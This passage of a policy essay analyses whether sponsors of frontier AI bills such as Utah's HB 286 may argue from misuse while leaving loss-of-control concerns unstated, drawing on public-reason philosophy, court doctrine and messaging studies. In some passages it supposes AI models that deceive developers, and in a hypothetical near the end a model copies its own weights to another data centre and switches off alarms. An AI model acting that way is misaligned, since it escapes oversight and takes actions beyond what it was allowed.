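They proposed that the groups set the disagreement aside when nobody is likely to settle it soon and both groups urgently want something done about a practical problem. One of their examples is a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people want such a norm because they worry about criminals and misinformation, and others because they worry about the open development of very advanced systems. Another example is the regulation of military AI, on which activists and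 lawyers from both groups had already worked together for years.

Stix and Maas also looked at earlier technologies. They suggest that a public dispute among nanotechnologists in the early 2000s, which left people with a caricature of the field, may have reduced the researchers' influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems did better. They kept to concrete goals, persuaded important officials and prepared the way for the arms control treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that unity helps, but a handful of examples can't prove it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had their own reasons for signing the treaty.

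They admit that such agreements have several weaknesses:

- An agreement can be brittle, because people who never examined their disagreement don't know which future question will bring it back.
- It is a stopgap, and a hasty deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a better one.
- It may settle on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which stops the argument without producing a policy.
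- It assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying dispute is intractable, and other people might contest both.

The last of these is the most difficult for defenders of AI laws, because many opponents of SB 1047 denied that there was any urgency, and a defence that assumes urgency will not persuade them.

The cooperation Stix and Maas proposed also differs from what happened in Utah, where the committee heard about a teenager and a chatbot. Stix and Maas were writing about researchers whose concerns were already public, so a researcher on discrimination who joined a campaign with someone worried about superintelligence would have known about that worry.

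### A different reason for each citizen

Philosophers who think governments must justify laws to every reasonable citizen disagree about whether everyone has to get the same justification. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) distinguishes the consensus view, on which only shared reasons count, from the convergence view, which Kevin Vallier developed with Gerald Gaus. On the convergence view, a law is justified if each citizen has a sufficient reason to accept it, even if no two have the same reason.

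Paul Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, defends convergence with the example of a law that utilitarians accept because it increases utility and Christians accept because it agrees with the Bible. Everyone has a reason to accept the law, even though no single reason persuades them all. He adds that a law must meet this standard to be legitimate, but that meeting it may not be enough, since the law might also have to be constitutional and pass by a democratic vote.

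Convergence gives Okafor an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. She can talk about extinction as much as she likes, provided that people who reject her fear have some other sufficient reason to accept the bill, such as the threat of bioweapons. Billingham argues more generally that if reasons don't have to be shared, citizens may appeal to any reason they think relevant. So convergence mostly makes it easier to be candid. It doesn't support a senator who keeps quiet about loss of control because her reason is too controversial to use in public.

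The view is very demanding in another way. Suppose a well-informed citizen thinks the risks from bioweapons and loss of control are both overblown. She has no sufficient reason to accept the senators' bill, and on a strict reading her dissent alone means the law is not justified. Billingham would correct for obvious mistakes and for information she could easily have found, so she couldn't block the bill merely because she had never heard of the Hugging Face breach. But she could still block it if she had read all the evidence and remained unconvinced.

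Citizens also disagree about whether a law meets the standard. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham discusses the resulting dilemma. If the state may impose a law on people who don't believe it is publicly justified, the theory permits something close to the moral authoritarianism it was meant to avoid. If the state may not, it can legitimately impose few laws or none.

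Sunstein's idea is less demanding, because he describes how people who disagree manage to settle on a rule without giving every dissenter a veto. That makes it more useful to a legislature that decides by majority, though it offers less protection to the minority.

### Opponents who agreed in public

People with very different views of AI have sometimes reached agreements of this kind without hiding anything from each other. In 2024 Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, wrote an article for *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left over his fears about where AI was heading. They called for more transparency from frontier developers, including public disclosure when a model still in development reached a major new capability, and protection for whistleblowers.

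Their article is good evidence that people can want companies to disclose more without sharing Kokotajlo's fears. Both men had published their disagreements widely, so readers didn't have to guess whether either was hiding his motive. But transparency is a fairly light burden on companies, and the article doesn't show that the two would have agreed on a law with a shutdown power.

A year later, in 2025, Kokotajlo took part in a second agreement, this time with Narayanan and Kapoor. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superhuman and may kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to inventions such as electricity that took decades to spread through the economy. In their joint statement, the two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might transform the world, but agreed that transparency, auditing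 and reporting were beneficial and that governments should get better at following what AI companies were doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained how they could accept such policies. They end their essay on existential risk by asking governments to choose policies that suit "a range of possible estimates of AI risk", including the estimate that the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence when making policy.

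This advice is useful, but it should apply to each part of a bill rather than to the bill as a whole. A bill can help on balance even if existential risk is zero, and still contain a clause that would be pointless without that risk.

### A test for each clause

A clause passes the misuse-sufficiency test if its benefit against misuse alone outweighs its downsides. Benefits against loss of control do not count, however large.

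Suppose a bill has two clauses, one on securing model weights and one on reporting how a company uses its models internally. The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units of cost and benefit.

| | Cost | Benefit against misuse | Benefit against loss of control | On misuse alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 10 | 15 | Not needed | Passes by 5 |
| Internal-use reports | 4 | 1 | 12 | Fails by 3 |
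| Both together | 14 | 16 | At least 12 | Passes by 2 |

This defence easily covers weight security, because a legislator who thinks rogue AI is a fantasy still has good reason to vote for it. It doesn't cover internal-use reports. They are an excellent idea if the figure of 12 is right, but a legislator can't see why unless she already believes something about loss of control.

The bundle passes, and a sponsor could truthfully say that the bill as a whole is worthwhile as a protection against misuse. But the net benefit comes entirely from weight security, which makes up for the net loss from the reporting clause. A legislator who cares only about misuse gains 2 units from the bundle and would gain 5 without the reporting clause.

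A clause that fails the test depends on the disputed premise, but it can still be a good clause, and the legislator may not need to accept much of the premise to support it. If she gives the benefit against loss of control a quarter of its stated weight, the reports yield 1 plus 3, which equals their cost of 4. At any higher weight, they are worth having. A sponsor can therefore still argue for the clause, but the argument has to be about loss of control.

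The misuse-sufficiency test is also stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, which is to ask what would be left if existential risk were negligible. An AI system can escape control without threatening humanity. Suppose that 5 of the 12 units come from preventing accidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody died. The reports would then yield 6 units without counting existential risk, so they would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor but fail the test. A legislator who finds talk of extinction silly could reasonably vote for the reports after hearing about the breach.

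The arithmetic should count only the benefit a clause adds to what companies would do anyway. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do as they are told. Companies also already try to secure their models, since no developer wants a rival to steal them. Nobody can measure a clause's benefit against bioweapons very well either, so legislators who apply the test still rely on a disputed forecast, though it is somewhat less disputed than the one the test removes.

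### Three clauses of HB 286

The three clauses of Utah's HB 286 (text on the Utah Legislature's website) that bear most directly on this question give different results. These results are judgements, because nobody has published estimates of the clauses' costs and benefits.

The clause on weights would have required a large developer to explain in its safety plan how it protected unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It probably passes, because someone who steals an unreleased model gets a copy without the safeguards that the public version would have, and the thief may well be an employee. The developer would also have had to follow its published plan, so it couldn't have promised strong security and then neglected it. The main doubt is how much the clause would have added to what companies already do to protect their own property.

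The clause on incident reports also passes the test. It covered theft of a model's weights, disasters that had already happened, loss of control, and certain cases of deception by a model. If thieves take a model that could help make a weapon, the authorities have an obvious interest in knowing. The burden on developers was small, because they only had to report an incident after discovering it, and most would seldom have had anything to report.

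But this clause is itself a small bundle of provisions. The duty to report that a model has deceived its developer is mainly about loss of control. It would probably have failed as a separate clause, but only narrowly, because it would have cost so little.

Concern about misuse alone probably would not have persuaded many legislators to require quarterly reports on internal use. The reports offered some protection against abuse by a company's own staff, and the extra cost was modest because they only summarised assessments of the risks of internal use that the safety plan already had to cover. But the state office that received them had no power under the bill to stop anything. It could pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

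Ball and Kokotajlo's article suggests another argument for these reports, which is that the public should know what companies are building. That argument fits HB 286 badly, because the state could have classified the reports as protected records, and the office's annual report would have contained only anonymised totals. Voters would have learned very little from the reports about any particular company's models.

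### A cheaper remedy for misuse

A clause can pass the test and still be a poor way of dealing with misuse. The test compares the clause with doing nothing, but a legislator who cares only about misuse should compare it with the best alternative.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simpler security rule deals only with intruders from outside the company. It costs 6 and yields a benefit of 13 against misuse, a surplus of 7. The full rule, which also limits what programs inside the company can reach, costs 10 and yields 15, a surplus of 5. Both rules are therefore justified on misuse grounds alone. But moving from the simpler rule to the full one costs another 4 and adds only 2 in benefit against misuse, so the extra expense is justified only if the benefit against loss of control is counted too. A sponsor who presents the full rule as the obvious answer to hackers is leaving out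 that part of the justification.

The alternative may also have nothing to do with AI models. A legislature worried about engineered pandemics could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. This would hinder attackers equally whether they got help from an AI model or a textbook.

The best reply is that alternatives often cover less than they seem to. Checking DNA orders doesn't prevent cyberattacks, and a rule that deals only with outsiders would not cover a dishonest employee, as HB 286 did by mentioning internal parties. Legislators also rarely get to choose the best imaginable law. If nobody has introduced the simpler rule, voting against the full one leaves the model weights less protected.

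That reply is good enough for a legislator who has to vote tomorrow, but it is less convincing from the bill's sponsor, who could have introduced a less strict version. The sensible fix is to apply the test to each increase in strictness as well as to each clause, which would show how much of the bill depends on concerns about loss of control.

### Who decides how strict the law is?

People who agree on a rule for different reasons may disagree as soon as someone has to apply it. Sunstein describes a version of this problem. Legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave a margin of safety. People who were not parties to the agreement then have to decide what these words require.

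HB 286 left many such decisions open. Each developer would have defined its own thresholds for when a model was dangerous. It could have redacted its published plan to protect trade secrets or security. It could also have asked the state for permission to report on internal use less often than every three months, and the bill set no standard for granting it.

That last decision shows why motive might matter after all. Suppose a company asks to report once a year. An official who thinks the reports exist to catch employees who abuse a model might agree, since an annual check would be enough. An official who thinks they exist to catch a model that evades oversight would refuse, because a model's abilities can change a great deal in a year. The wording the legislators agreed on doesn't settle the case, so officials will look for a purpose to guide them.

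Defenders can reply that legislators should agree on a law's details and need not agree on the reasons for them. Sunstein's speed limit works this way, since nobody needs a theory of road safety to understand a limit of 60. Much of HB 286 is similarly specific. Its deadlines for reporting incidents were the same as SB 53's, and it capped the penalty at $1 million the first time a company broke the rules and at $3 million each time after that. Someone worried about hackers and someone worried about rogue models could negotiate these numbers and accept the result.

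Disagreement also returns under laws whose supporters all shared a motive, and legislatures have ordinary ways of dealing with it. For example, HB 286 would have required the office to recommend changes to a legislative committee every year from 2027.

This answers most of the objection, but some terms are hard to define precisely. No numerical threshold can establish when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Unless legislators explain what they are worried about, officials applying such a clause will have to guess.

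### Do people have to disclose their reasons?

Defenders of misuse arguments often cite Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement as though it allowed sponsors to keep quiet about loss of control. Critics can answer that such an agreement requires people to know that they disagree and to put the disagreement aside. If Silva never mentions loss of control, her colleague thinks that they agree and has nothing to put aside.

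The best reply is that a person needs her own reason to accept a rule but doesn't need to know anyone else's. Drivers don't ask one another why they support the speed limit. If weight security is worth its cost as a defence against thieves, Silva's colleague is right to vote for it, even if he learns that she had a different reason in mind.

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong objects to this. Suppose Alf and Betty support a law for different reasons, and each thinks the other's reason is false. Quong argues that Alf can't sincerely claim the law is justified to Betty, because he believes she has accepted it by mistake. Billingham replies that people can have a good reason, given what they believe, even if someone else rejects it. Deborah doesn't accept the authority of the Torah, but she can see that Charles, who does, has a reason not to eat pork. She isn't manipulating him if she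 relies on that reason.

Billingham's answer works well for religion, but he makes an exception that matters more for AI. Alf manipulates Betty if he supports a law that she accepts because of information he knows to be false. Suppose Silva has seen test results showing that current models give terrorists no useful help, and her colleague hasn't. She can't treat his fear of bioweapons as Deborah treats Charles's faith, because she could quickly correct it. Disputes about AI depend on this kind of evidence much more often than disputes about pork do.

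Even if Silva sincerely believes in the threat, the reply covers only clauses that pass the test. Internal-use reports fail it, because her colleague has no sufficient reason of his own to accept them. He may not notice this, since the bundle as a whole looks worthwhile to him. He can't ask her to defend or drop the reporting clause unless he understands what it is for.

But he only needs someone to tell him that the reports are mainly a precaution against models that evade control, which is less than critics of misuse arguments usually demand. A legislative analyst could tell him this as well as Silva could, and he doesn't need to know how Silva feels about rogue AI. The staff analysis of SB 1047 did something similar for the shutdown requirement. In Utah, neither the official summary of HB 286 nor the published accounts of Fiefia's speeches mentioned the quarterly reports.

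### Can child-safety rules reduce frontier risks?

The misuse-sufficiency test doesn't cover present harm to children, because it concerns only misuse in which people cause mass harm. HB 286's child protection plan therefore needs its own justification. Some advocates think, however, that rules for children could also make frontier AI safer, which would give people who worry about catastrophe an honest reason to support them.

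Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports this argument from Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media. Common Sense had lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, which originally would have required AI companies to put their products through a safety audit. Governor Newsom vetoed a weaker version because he thought it might end up banning minors from using the products altogether. Weiss compares AI to a car seat, which has to pass tests before anyone can put a child in it. He thinks that if testers looked for a broader range of harms, they would also help prevent AI-assisted weapons and loss of control.

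Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, argues that adults fall for a flattering chatbot just as children do, so fixing the chatbot would protect everyone. She prefers regulating how companies design their products, because rules about particular harms miss the ones nobody has thought of yet.

The car seat comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone knows what a crash is, so one kind of test is enough for car seats, but AI risks need different kinds. Testers have to study long, intimate conversations to find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. They need biologists to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, and they have to give a model access to a computer network and watch it to find out whether it would copy its own weights. A company could do the first kind of test very well and learn almost nothing about the other two risks.

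HB 286 had the same limit, since its child protection plan covered only chatbots. But its rules on child safety and catastrophic risk shared procedures. Developers would have had to report both kinds of incident to the same state office within 15 days. They would also have had to explain in both plans how they used outside assessors, and the whistleblower rules covered threats to minors and to the public. If Utah had set up these procedures for children alone, a later legislature could have extended them to catastrophic risks without starting again. Supporters of frontier rules would see that as a benefit, while TechNet would presumably see it as a reason for suspicion.

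Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Transformer also interviewed, worries that separate laws for separate risks will become a patchwork with gaps. He would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children included.

In *AI & Child Safety*, the policy writer Anton Leicht goes further, arguing that narrow child-safety rules, such as age checks and special modes for minors, would mostly fail even at protecting children. Children lie about their age or talk their parents into giving them an adult account. When Britain introduced its Online Safety Act, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply, and he says there is substantial evidence that minors drove much of the increase. Rules can also push users towards worse services, as Leicht says happened when Louisiana restricted pornography and people moved from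 large sites that obeyed the law to less responsible ones.

He also expects such rules to help companies avoid blame. Once a company has an age check, it can say after a tragedy that the system worked and the child, the parents or the school got round it. And he fears that a narrow fix would use up the political attention that a teenager's death brings, leaving the larger problem of persuasive chatbots unaddressed.

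Leicht overstates the first point when he says that age limits "really work nowhere". A surge in VPN downloads shows that many people got round the British rules, but not how many children the rules kept out. His worry about blame is more persuasive, since a company can obviously benefit from a rule that lets it blame someone else.

HB 286 required no age checks, so it wasn't the sort of law he had in mind. It would have made companies look for dangers to children and publish what they found, and that work is harder to treat as a parent's responsibility. His point about worse services applies a little, because a lonely teenager who moved from ChatGPT to a small companion app would have lost the bill's protection.

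Leicht wants legislators to use the concern about children to pass a broader law. He suggests they set safety goals and license private organisations to work out how companies should meet them. But he recommends this mainly for near-term harms, not long-term risks. Such a law might protect adults as well as children from a manipulative chatbot, but bioweapons and loss of control would probably still need a separate law.

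## How courts and legislative rules treat unstated motives

Suppose the senators' bill becomes law, and a developer bound by it learns that Dunne lied about her reasons. A court would almost certainly refuse to strike down the law on that ground. The developer would have a real chance of winning, however, if the head of a federal agency had imposed the same rules and told the same lie.

American law has no general rule on whether an unstated motive matters. Judges mostly ignore the motives behind ordinary economic legislation, but they occasionally reject an agency's decision because its stated reason was false. They treat the two differently largely because an agency uses power delegated by a legislature, which acts on its own authority. Many state constitutions also limit what a bill may contain and say what its title must disclose, regardless of the sponsor's motive.

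### A conceivable reason is enough

The leading case on economic laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 Act required cable television systems to get a franchise from local government, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership or management and didn't use public rights of way. Some companies put a satellite dish on one roof and ran wires to the neighbouring buildings. They needed a franchise if the buildings had separate owners but not if they shared an owner, and the companies complained that this difference made no sense.

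When a lower court told the Federal Communications Commission, which administered the Act, to justify the distinction, the Commission replied that it knew of no good policy reason beyond those that one of the court's judges had suggested. The lower court ruled for the companies, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, relying on two possible reasons for the distinction. Tenants with a single landlord could bargain through him and might need less protection. Where buildings had separate owners, the first company to install a dish could connect the neighbours cheaply, undercut any rival and still overcharge.

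Under rational-basis review, an economic law survives a claim of unequal treatment if any reasonably conceivable facts could justify it, even if the legislature was speculating without evidence. The challenger has to rule out every possible justification. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it was "constitutionally irrelevant" whether such a justification had actually moved Congress. *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), a law review article, quotes the Court's explanation that "we never require a legislature to articulate its reasons for enacting a statute." Challengers do sometimes win, as the article's title suggests.

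Frontier AI laws are easy to defend under this test. A developer might object that SB 53 makes a company with $501 million in annual revenue publish a safety plan but spares one with $499 million. The state's lawyers could answer that bigger companies can better afford the work, and judges give legislatures wide leeway in drawing such lines. It would not matter whether Scott Wiener was more afraid of bioweapons or of rogue AI. The lawyers could even cite loss of control to defend a law whose sponsors had never mentioned it.

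Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in the cable case but called the test "tantamount to no review at all." He thought the Constitution demands more than a conceivable explanation when Congress burdens one group and spares a similar one. He is right that the test invalidates very few laws. But he wasn't asking for proof of anyone's private thoughts, since he was willing to presume that Congress had wanted to let owners use their property freely. Silva's speech about bioweapons would probably have met his standard.

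Judges look more closely at laws that classify people by race or infringe fundamental rights. A hidden wish to discriminate by race can make a law unconstitutional, which fits the intuition behind Michael Neblo's example of the racist with respectable arguments. AI developers can't claim that protection, but they might argue that a duty to publish safety plans forces them to speak. The cable companies also made a free speech argument, which the Court left to the lower court.

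Courts can decide even a free speech case without searching for motives. Elena Kagan's article *Private Speech, Public Purpose*, written before she joined the Supreme Court, describes how the justices in *United States v. O'Brien* refused to look for an "illicit legislative motive" and considered only the law's effect on speech.

### The census question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court treated an executive agency very differently. In March 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

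More than 12,000 pages of internal documents suggested otherwise. Ross had started work on the citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale." The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

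By five votes to four, the Court found that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to Ross's department for a better explanation. In the same opinion, a different majority concluded that the evidence before Ross reasonably supported his choice. He lost because the reason he gave, though adequate, was not his actual reason. The law in the cable case survived even though nobody could say what Congress's reason had been.

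The Court did not ban the question, and Ross could in principle have tried again with a true explanation, but in practice the ruling ended the policy. It came on June 27, 2019, and the government had told the courts that it had to finalise the census form by the end of that month. *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019) reports that the Justice Department announced on July 2 that the form would leave the question out.

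The ruling doesn't require officials to disclose all their motives. The Court accepted that they take office with preferences and often have unstated political reasons in addition to their stated ones. Judges will examine an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior."

Suppose Silva ran a federal agency with the power to issue the senators' rules. If she cited bioweapons and sincerely worried about them, a court should leave the rules alone even if she also feared loss of control. But if she had chosen the rules because of loss of control and then had her staff look for a more acceptable danger to cite, her position would be much like Ross's.

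### Why agencies owe reasons and legislatures do not

Congress had given Ross broad discretion over the form and content of the census. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions, courts check whether officials use such discretion reasonably. They can't do that if an official gives them invented reasons. The majority wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

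No other branch delegates power to a legislature, so it has no comparable duty to explain its reasoning to judges. Courts also want to protect the legislature's independence. And it is harder to find out why a whole chamber did something than why one cabinet secretary did, because, as Kenneth Shepsle argued, the chamber's members may all have different motives.

Dissenting in the census case, Thomas thought that even agencies deserved more protection. He warned that political opponents can easily allege deceit and that courts might end up in an "endless morass of discovery." His worry would be much more serious if judges applied the census ruling to legislation. A company that disliked SB 53 could demand the private messages of Wiener, the advocacy groups behind the bill, and every member who voted for it.

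In Utah, such a company would face a constitutional obstacle. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Constitution* bars anyone from questioning legislators "in any other place" about what they say in a speech or debate in either house. So nobody could have sued Doug Fiefia over his floor speech on HB 286, even if he had lied in it. Each house can punish its members, and an independent commission reviews ethics complaints, but neither is likely to treat leaving part of a bill out of a speech as an offence, because the practice is so common.

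Utah's HB 286 would have held AI companies to a stricter standard of disclosure than its sponsor, Fiefia. The bill would have prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement or omission" about catastrophic or child safety risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that talked about protecting teenagers but left out a serious risk of its model evading control might have had to pay a penalty. Fiefia could leave out the same risk in committee without breaking any law. A decent reason for this difference is that a company may know things about its models that no outsider can discover, whereas anyone could read Fiefia's bill.

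Voters are supposed to check legislators where courts don't. They can vote a sponsor out, and in Utah they can petition for a public vote on a new law unless two-thirds of the members of each house voted for it. A sponsor who keeps quiet about her reasons weakens that check. This is a good argument for candour, though it doesn't follow that judges should enforce it.

### One subject, clearly expressed in the title

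Some state constitutions limit one kind of concealment, whatever the legislators' motives, by requiring a bill's title to disclose its subject. Article VI, section 22 of Utah's constitution provides that, except for general appropriation bills and general revisions of the law, no bill may pass "containing more than one subject, which shall be clearly expressed in its title." Colorado has had nearly the same rule since 1876, according to Pelegrin's *Single Subject Requirement Prevents a Multitude of Evils*. Louisiana confines most bills to "one object" and requires a brief title "indicative of its object," according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Passage of Bills*. The federal Constitution has no such rule, so Congress can put unrelated measures in one bill.

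The single-subject rule makes it harder to pass a bundle of measures that would each fail separately, like the imaginary three-clause bill that passed 3–0. Legislators may also bundle measures for innocent reasons. Pelegrin imagines a legislator who has eight problems to solve but is allowed to introduce only five bills.

The clear-title rule protects people who don't read the whole bill. The title also has a formal role in Utah, where each house must read every bill by title three times unless two-thirds of its members agree to skip the readings.

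HB 286 never became law, and no court has ruled on how the rule would have applied to it, so that question can only be answered by analysis. The bill's long title, the summary at the top, describes an act on "transparency and whistleblower protections" for frontier models and then lists the main provisions, including a requirement for "public safety and child protection plans."

A challenger would argue that a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager and a model's escape from its developer are two subjects. Utah's lawyers would reply that the bill had one subject, which was what large AI developers must disclose about the dangers of their models. Both plans applied to the same companies, which would have reported to the same office and faced the same penalties. The state would probably win, because almost any substantial law covers several things, and legislators could hardly work if each one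 needed a separate bill. But the subject can't be unlimited, because if "artificial intelligence" counted as one subject, a bill could combine safety plans with rules on police cameras and school lessons.

The title would probably pass as well. A member who read the long title would have known that the bill contained a second plan besides the one for children. Section 22 requires the title to express the bill's subject, but not to list every danger or explain the sponsor's reasons. A court that looked only at the short title, "Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments", would still see that the bill concerned transparency, though the short title doesn't mention children or catastrophe.

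If HB 286 had been titled "Chatbot Child Protection Act" with the same text, a challenge to its catastrophic risk provisions would have had a much better chance, because nobody could have guessed from the title that they existed. The child protection plan might have survived, since the bill had a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court struck down one part. Fiefia's speeches matched this hypothetical title better than the real one, but the rule doesn't apply to speeches.

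### The cost of leaving a purpose out of the text

A legislator takes little legal risk by not mentioning a danger in a speech, but leaving it out of the law is much riskier because an agency has only the powers the legislature gives it.

In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) considered a federal plan to reduce carbon dioxide from power plants. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to base its emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar power. It expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38% to 27% by 2030, and it set limits that no existing coal plant could have met without this shift.

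The Court held that the agency had claimed too much power. In "extraordinary cases" of great economic and political significance, an agency needs more than a plausible reading of a statute and must point to "clear congressional authorization." According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Court reasoned that Congress rarely grants extraordinary power in vague or subtle language.

Several agencies had lost in the same way before. The Food and Drug Administration had authority over drugs and devices, but the Court refused to read this as covering tobacco. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could take measures needed to stop disease from spreading, but the Court did not let it use that power to halt evictions nationwide during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases the danger was real and the wording of the statute arguably covered what the agency did. It is still hard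 to predict which cases count as extraordinary. *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay for the Cato Institute named after the case, criticizes the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance.

Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had also deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. That deference ended in 2024, in a case that fishing companies brought against a rule making them pay for observers, according to ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Both rulings concern federal agencies, and state courts may treat state agencies differently.

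### A weapons law and a model with no user

Suppose Congress passes an AI Weapons Act. Its sponsors fear losing control of AI but speak publicly only about terrorists, and the drafters write the law to match. Its main clause allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to suspend a frontier model if "a person is using or attempting to use the model to make or release a weapon of mass destruction."

Two years later, an unreleased model copies its weights to a server in another company's data centre and begins switching off the alarms there. Nobody asked it to, and there is no sign of a weapon. The Secretary orders the developer to suspend every copy of the model. The developer insists it can fix the problem itself and sues.

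The Secretary's lawyers have to find a person who is using the model to make a weapon. The developer's engineers were using the model, but not for that purpose. The risk that a terrorist might steal the copy from the unprotected server is not enough either, because the clause covers what someone is doing or attempting. If a possible future theft were enough, the Secretary could suspend any model at any time. The order therefore fails on the plain words of the Act, and a court need not decide whether the case is extraordinary.

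One of the sponsors then tells a newspaper that she had meant the Act to cover rogue AI. Her statement doesn't help the Secretary, because judges who disregard legislators' intentions will ignore it, and those who consult the original debates will find speeches about terrorists.

A vaguer law that also let the Secretary act "in a comparable emergency" might work a little better. Under *Chevron*, a court might have accepted her view that a model's escape was comparable to a weapons attack. A judge would now decide that independently, and the rest of the clause mentions only weapons, which suggests that Congress did not have escapes in mind. The developer would also argue that Congress would not use so vague a phrase to grant a power to switch off the country's leading AI models. The judge might reject that argument, because suspending one model is a much smaller step than reorganising the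 electricity supply. But even if vague wording let the sponsors avoid a debate about rogue AI in Congress, the Secretary would have to argue the issue in court while the copied model kept running.

A law can cover loss of control without naming it if its wording is neutral about the cause. If the Act had let the Secretary suspend a model after "any unauthorised transfer of its weights", her order would have stood, even if every sponsor had talked only about thieves. HB 286 used this approach for reporting. Its list of critical safety incidents included the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, meaning their removal from the developer's systems, whether or not a human took them. But such a clause wouldn't cover a model that deceives the people who monitor it while staying on its developer's servers, because its weights haven't been transferred.

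An agency also needs the power to act on the danger a law names. HB 286 named models that evade control, but it would have let the state office make rules only on how people report incidents and on what companies could do instead if federal requirements were at least as strict. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have a much stronger case under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it both names loss of control and authorises shutdown orders.

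### Lawful but still open to criticism

If a developer challenged the law in court and lost, the complaint about democratic accountability would remain. Judges who uphold a law because they can conceive of a reason for it decide only that the sponsor's real reason is not a matter for the court, which leaves open whether the public should care about it. Dunne's law could survive every legal challenge, and the colleague who believed her would still have a serious grievance.

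Breaking one of these rules doesn't prove dishonesty either. A sponsor could explain every clause of her bill and all her reasons for it, and the bill could still violate Utah's constitution by covering two subjects.

A sponsor who fears loss of control over AI is safest naming that risk in the bill, even if she would rather not talk about it. Otherwise officials may lack the power to act in the emergency she feared. But once the bill names the risk, her opponents can quote that language, even if she leaves the risk out of her speeches.

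## Evidence on trust and backlash

A sponsor who names loss of control in her bill but talks only about hackers is guessing that talking about hackers will win her more votes than talking about rogue AI. She is also guessing that few people will care if they later find out what worried her most. Critics who warn of a backlash think people will care a great deal and oppose the next safety bill as a result.

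The disagreement comes down to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Talking about misuse or present harm wins more support than talking about loss of control or extinction.
- People punish a sponsor when they discover that her main reason was different from the one she gave.
- That punishment makes later AI safety laws harder to pass.

### Which dangers make people act

In a trial dated March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology founder posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the main results. Environmental damage scored 100,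 job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

The lab almost certainly set the most effective harm at 100 and scaled the others to match, because an average of 100 on an absolute scale would mean that every reader had given the most willing answer possible. So the score of 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act on it.

Relative scores also don't show how big the differences are. If they reflect how many extra people each message wins over, scores of 100 for the environment and 14 for extinction could mean 10 and about 1.4 extra people in every 100, or only 2 and about 0.3. A campaign would have much less reason to care about the difference in the second case.

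The scores also can't show how anyone would vote. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal for research of this kind, the lab's director planned to measure people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of them were willing to act. But signing a petition for regulation in general is very different from voting on a clause about model weights, and a legislator also has to consider cost, party and the details of the text.

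*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Extinction again came last, and messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Job losses did better in this test than in the Social Change Lab's, perhaps because people can worry about something without being ready to act on it, as the LessWrong essay points out.

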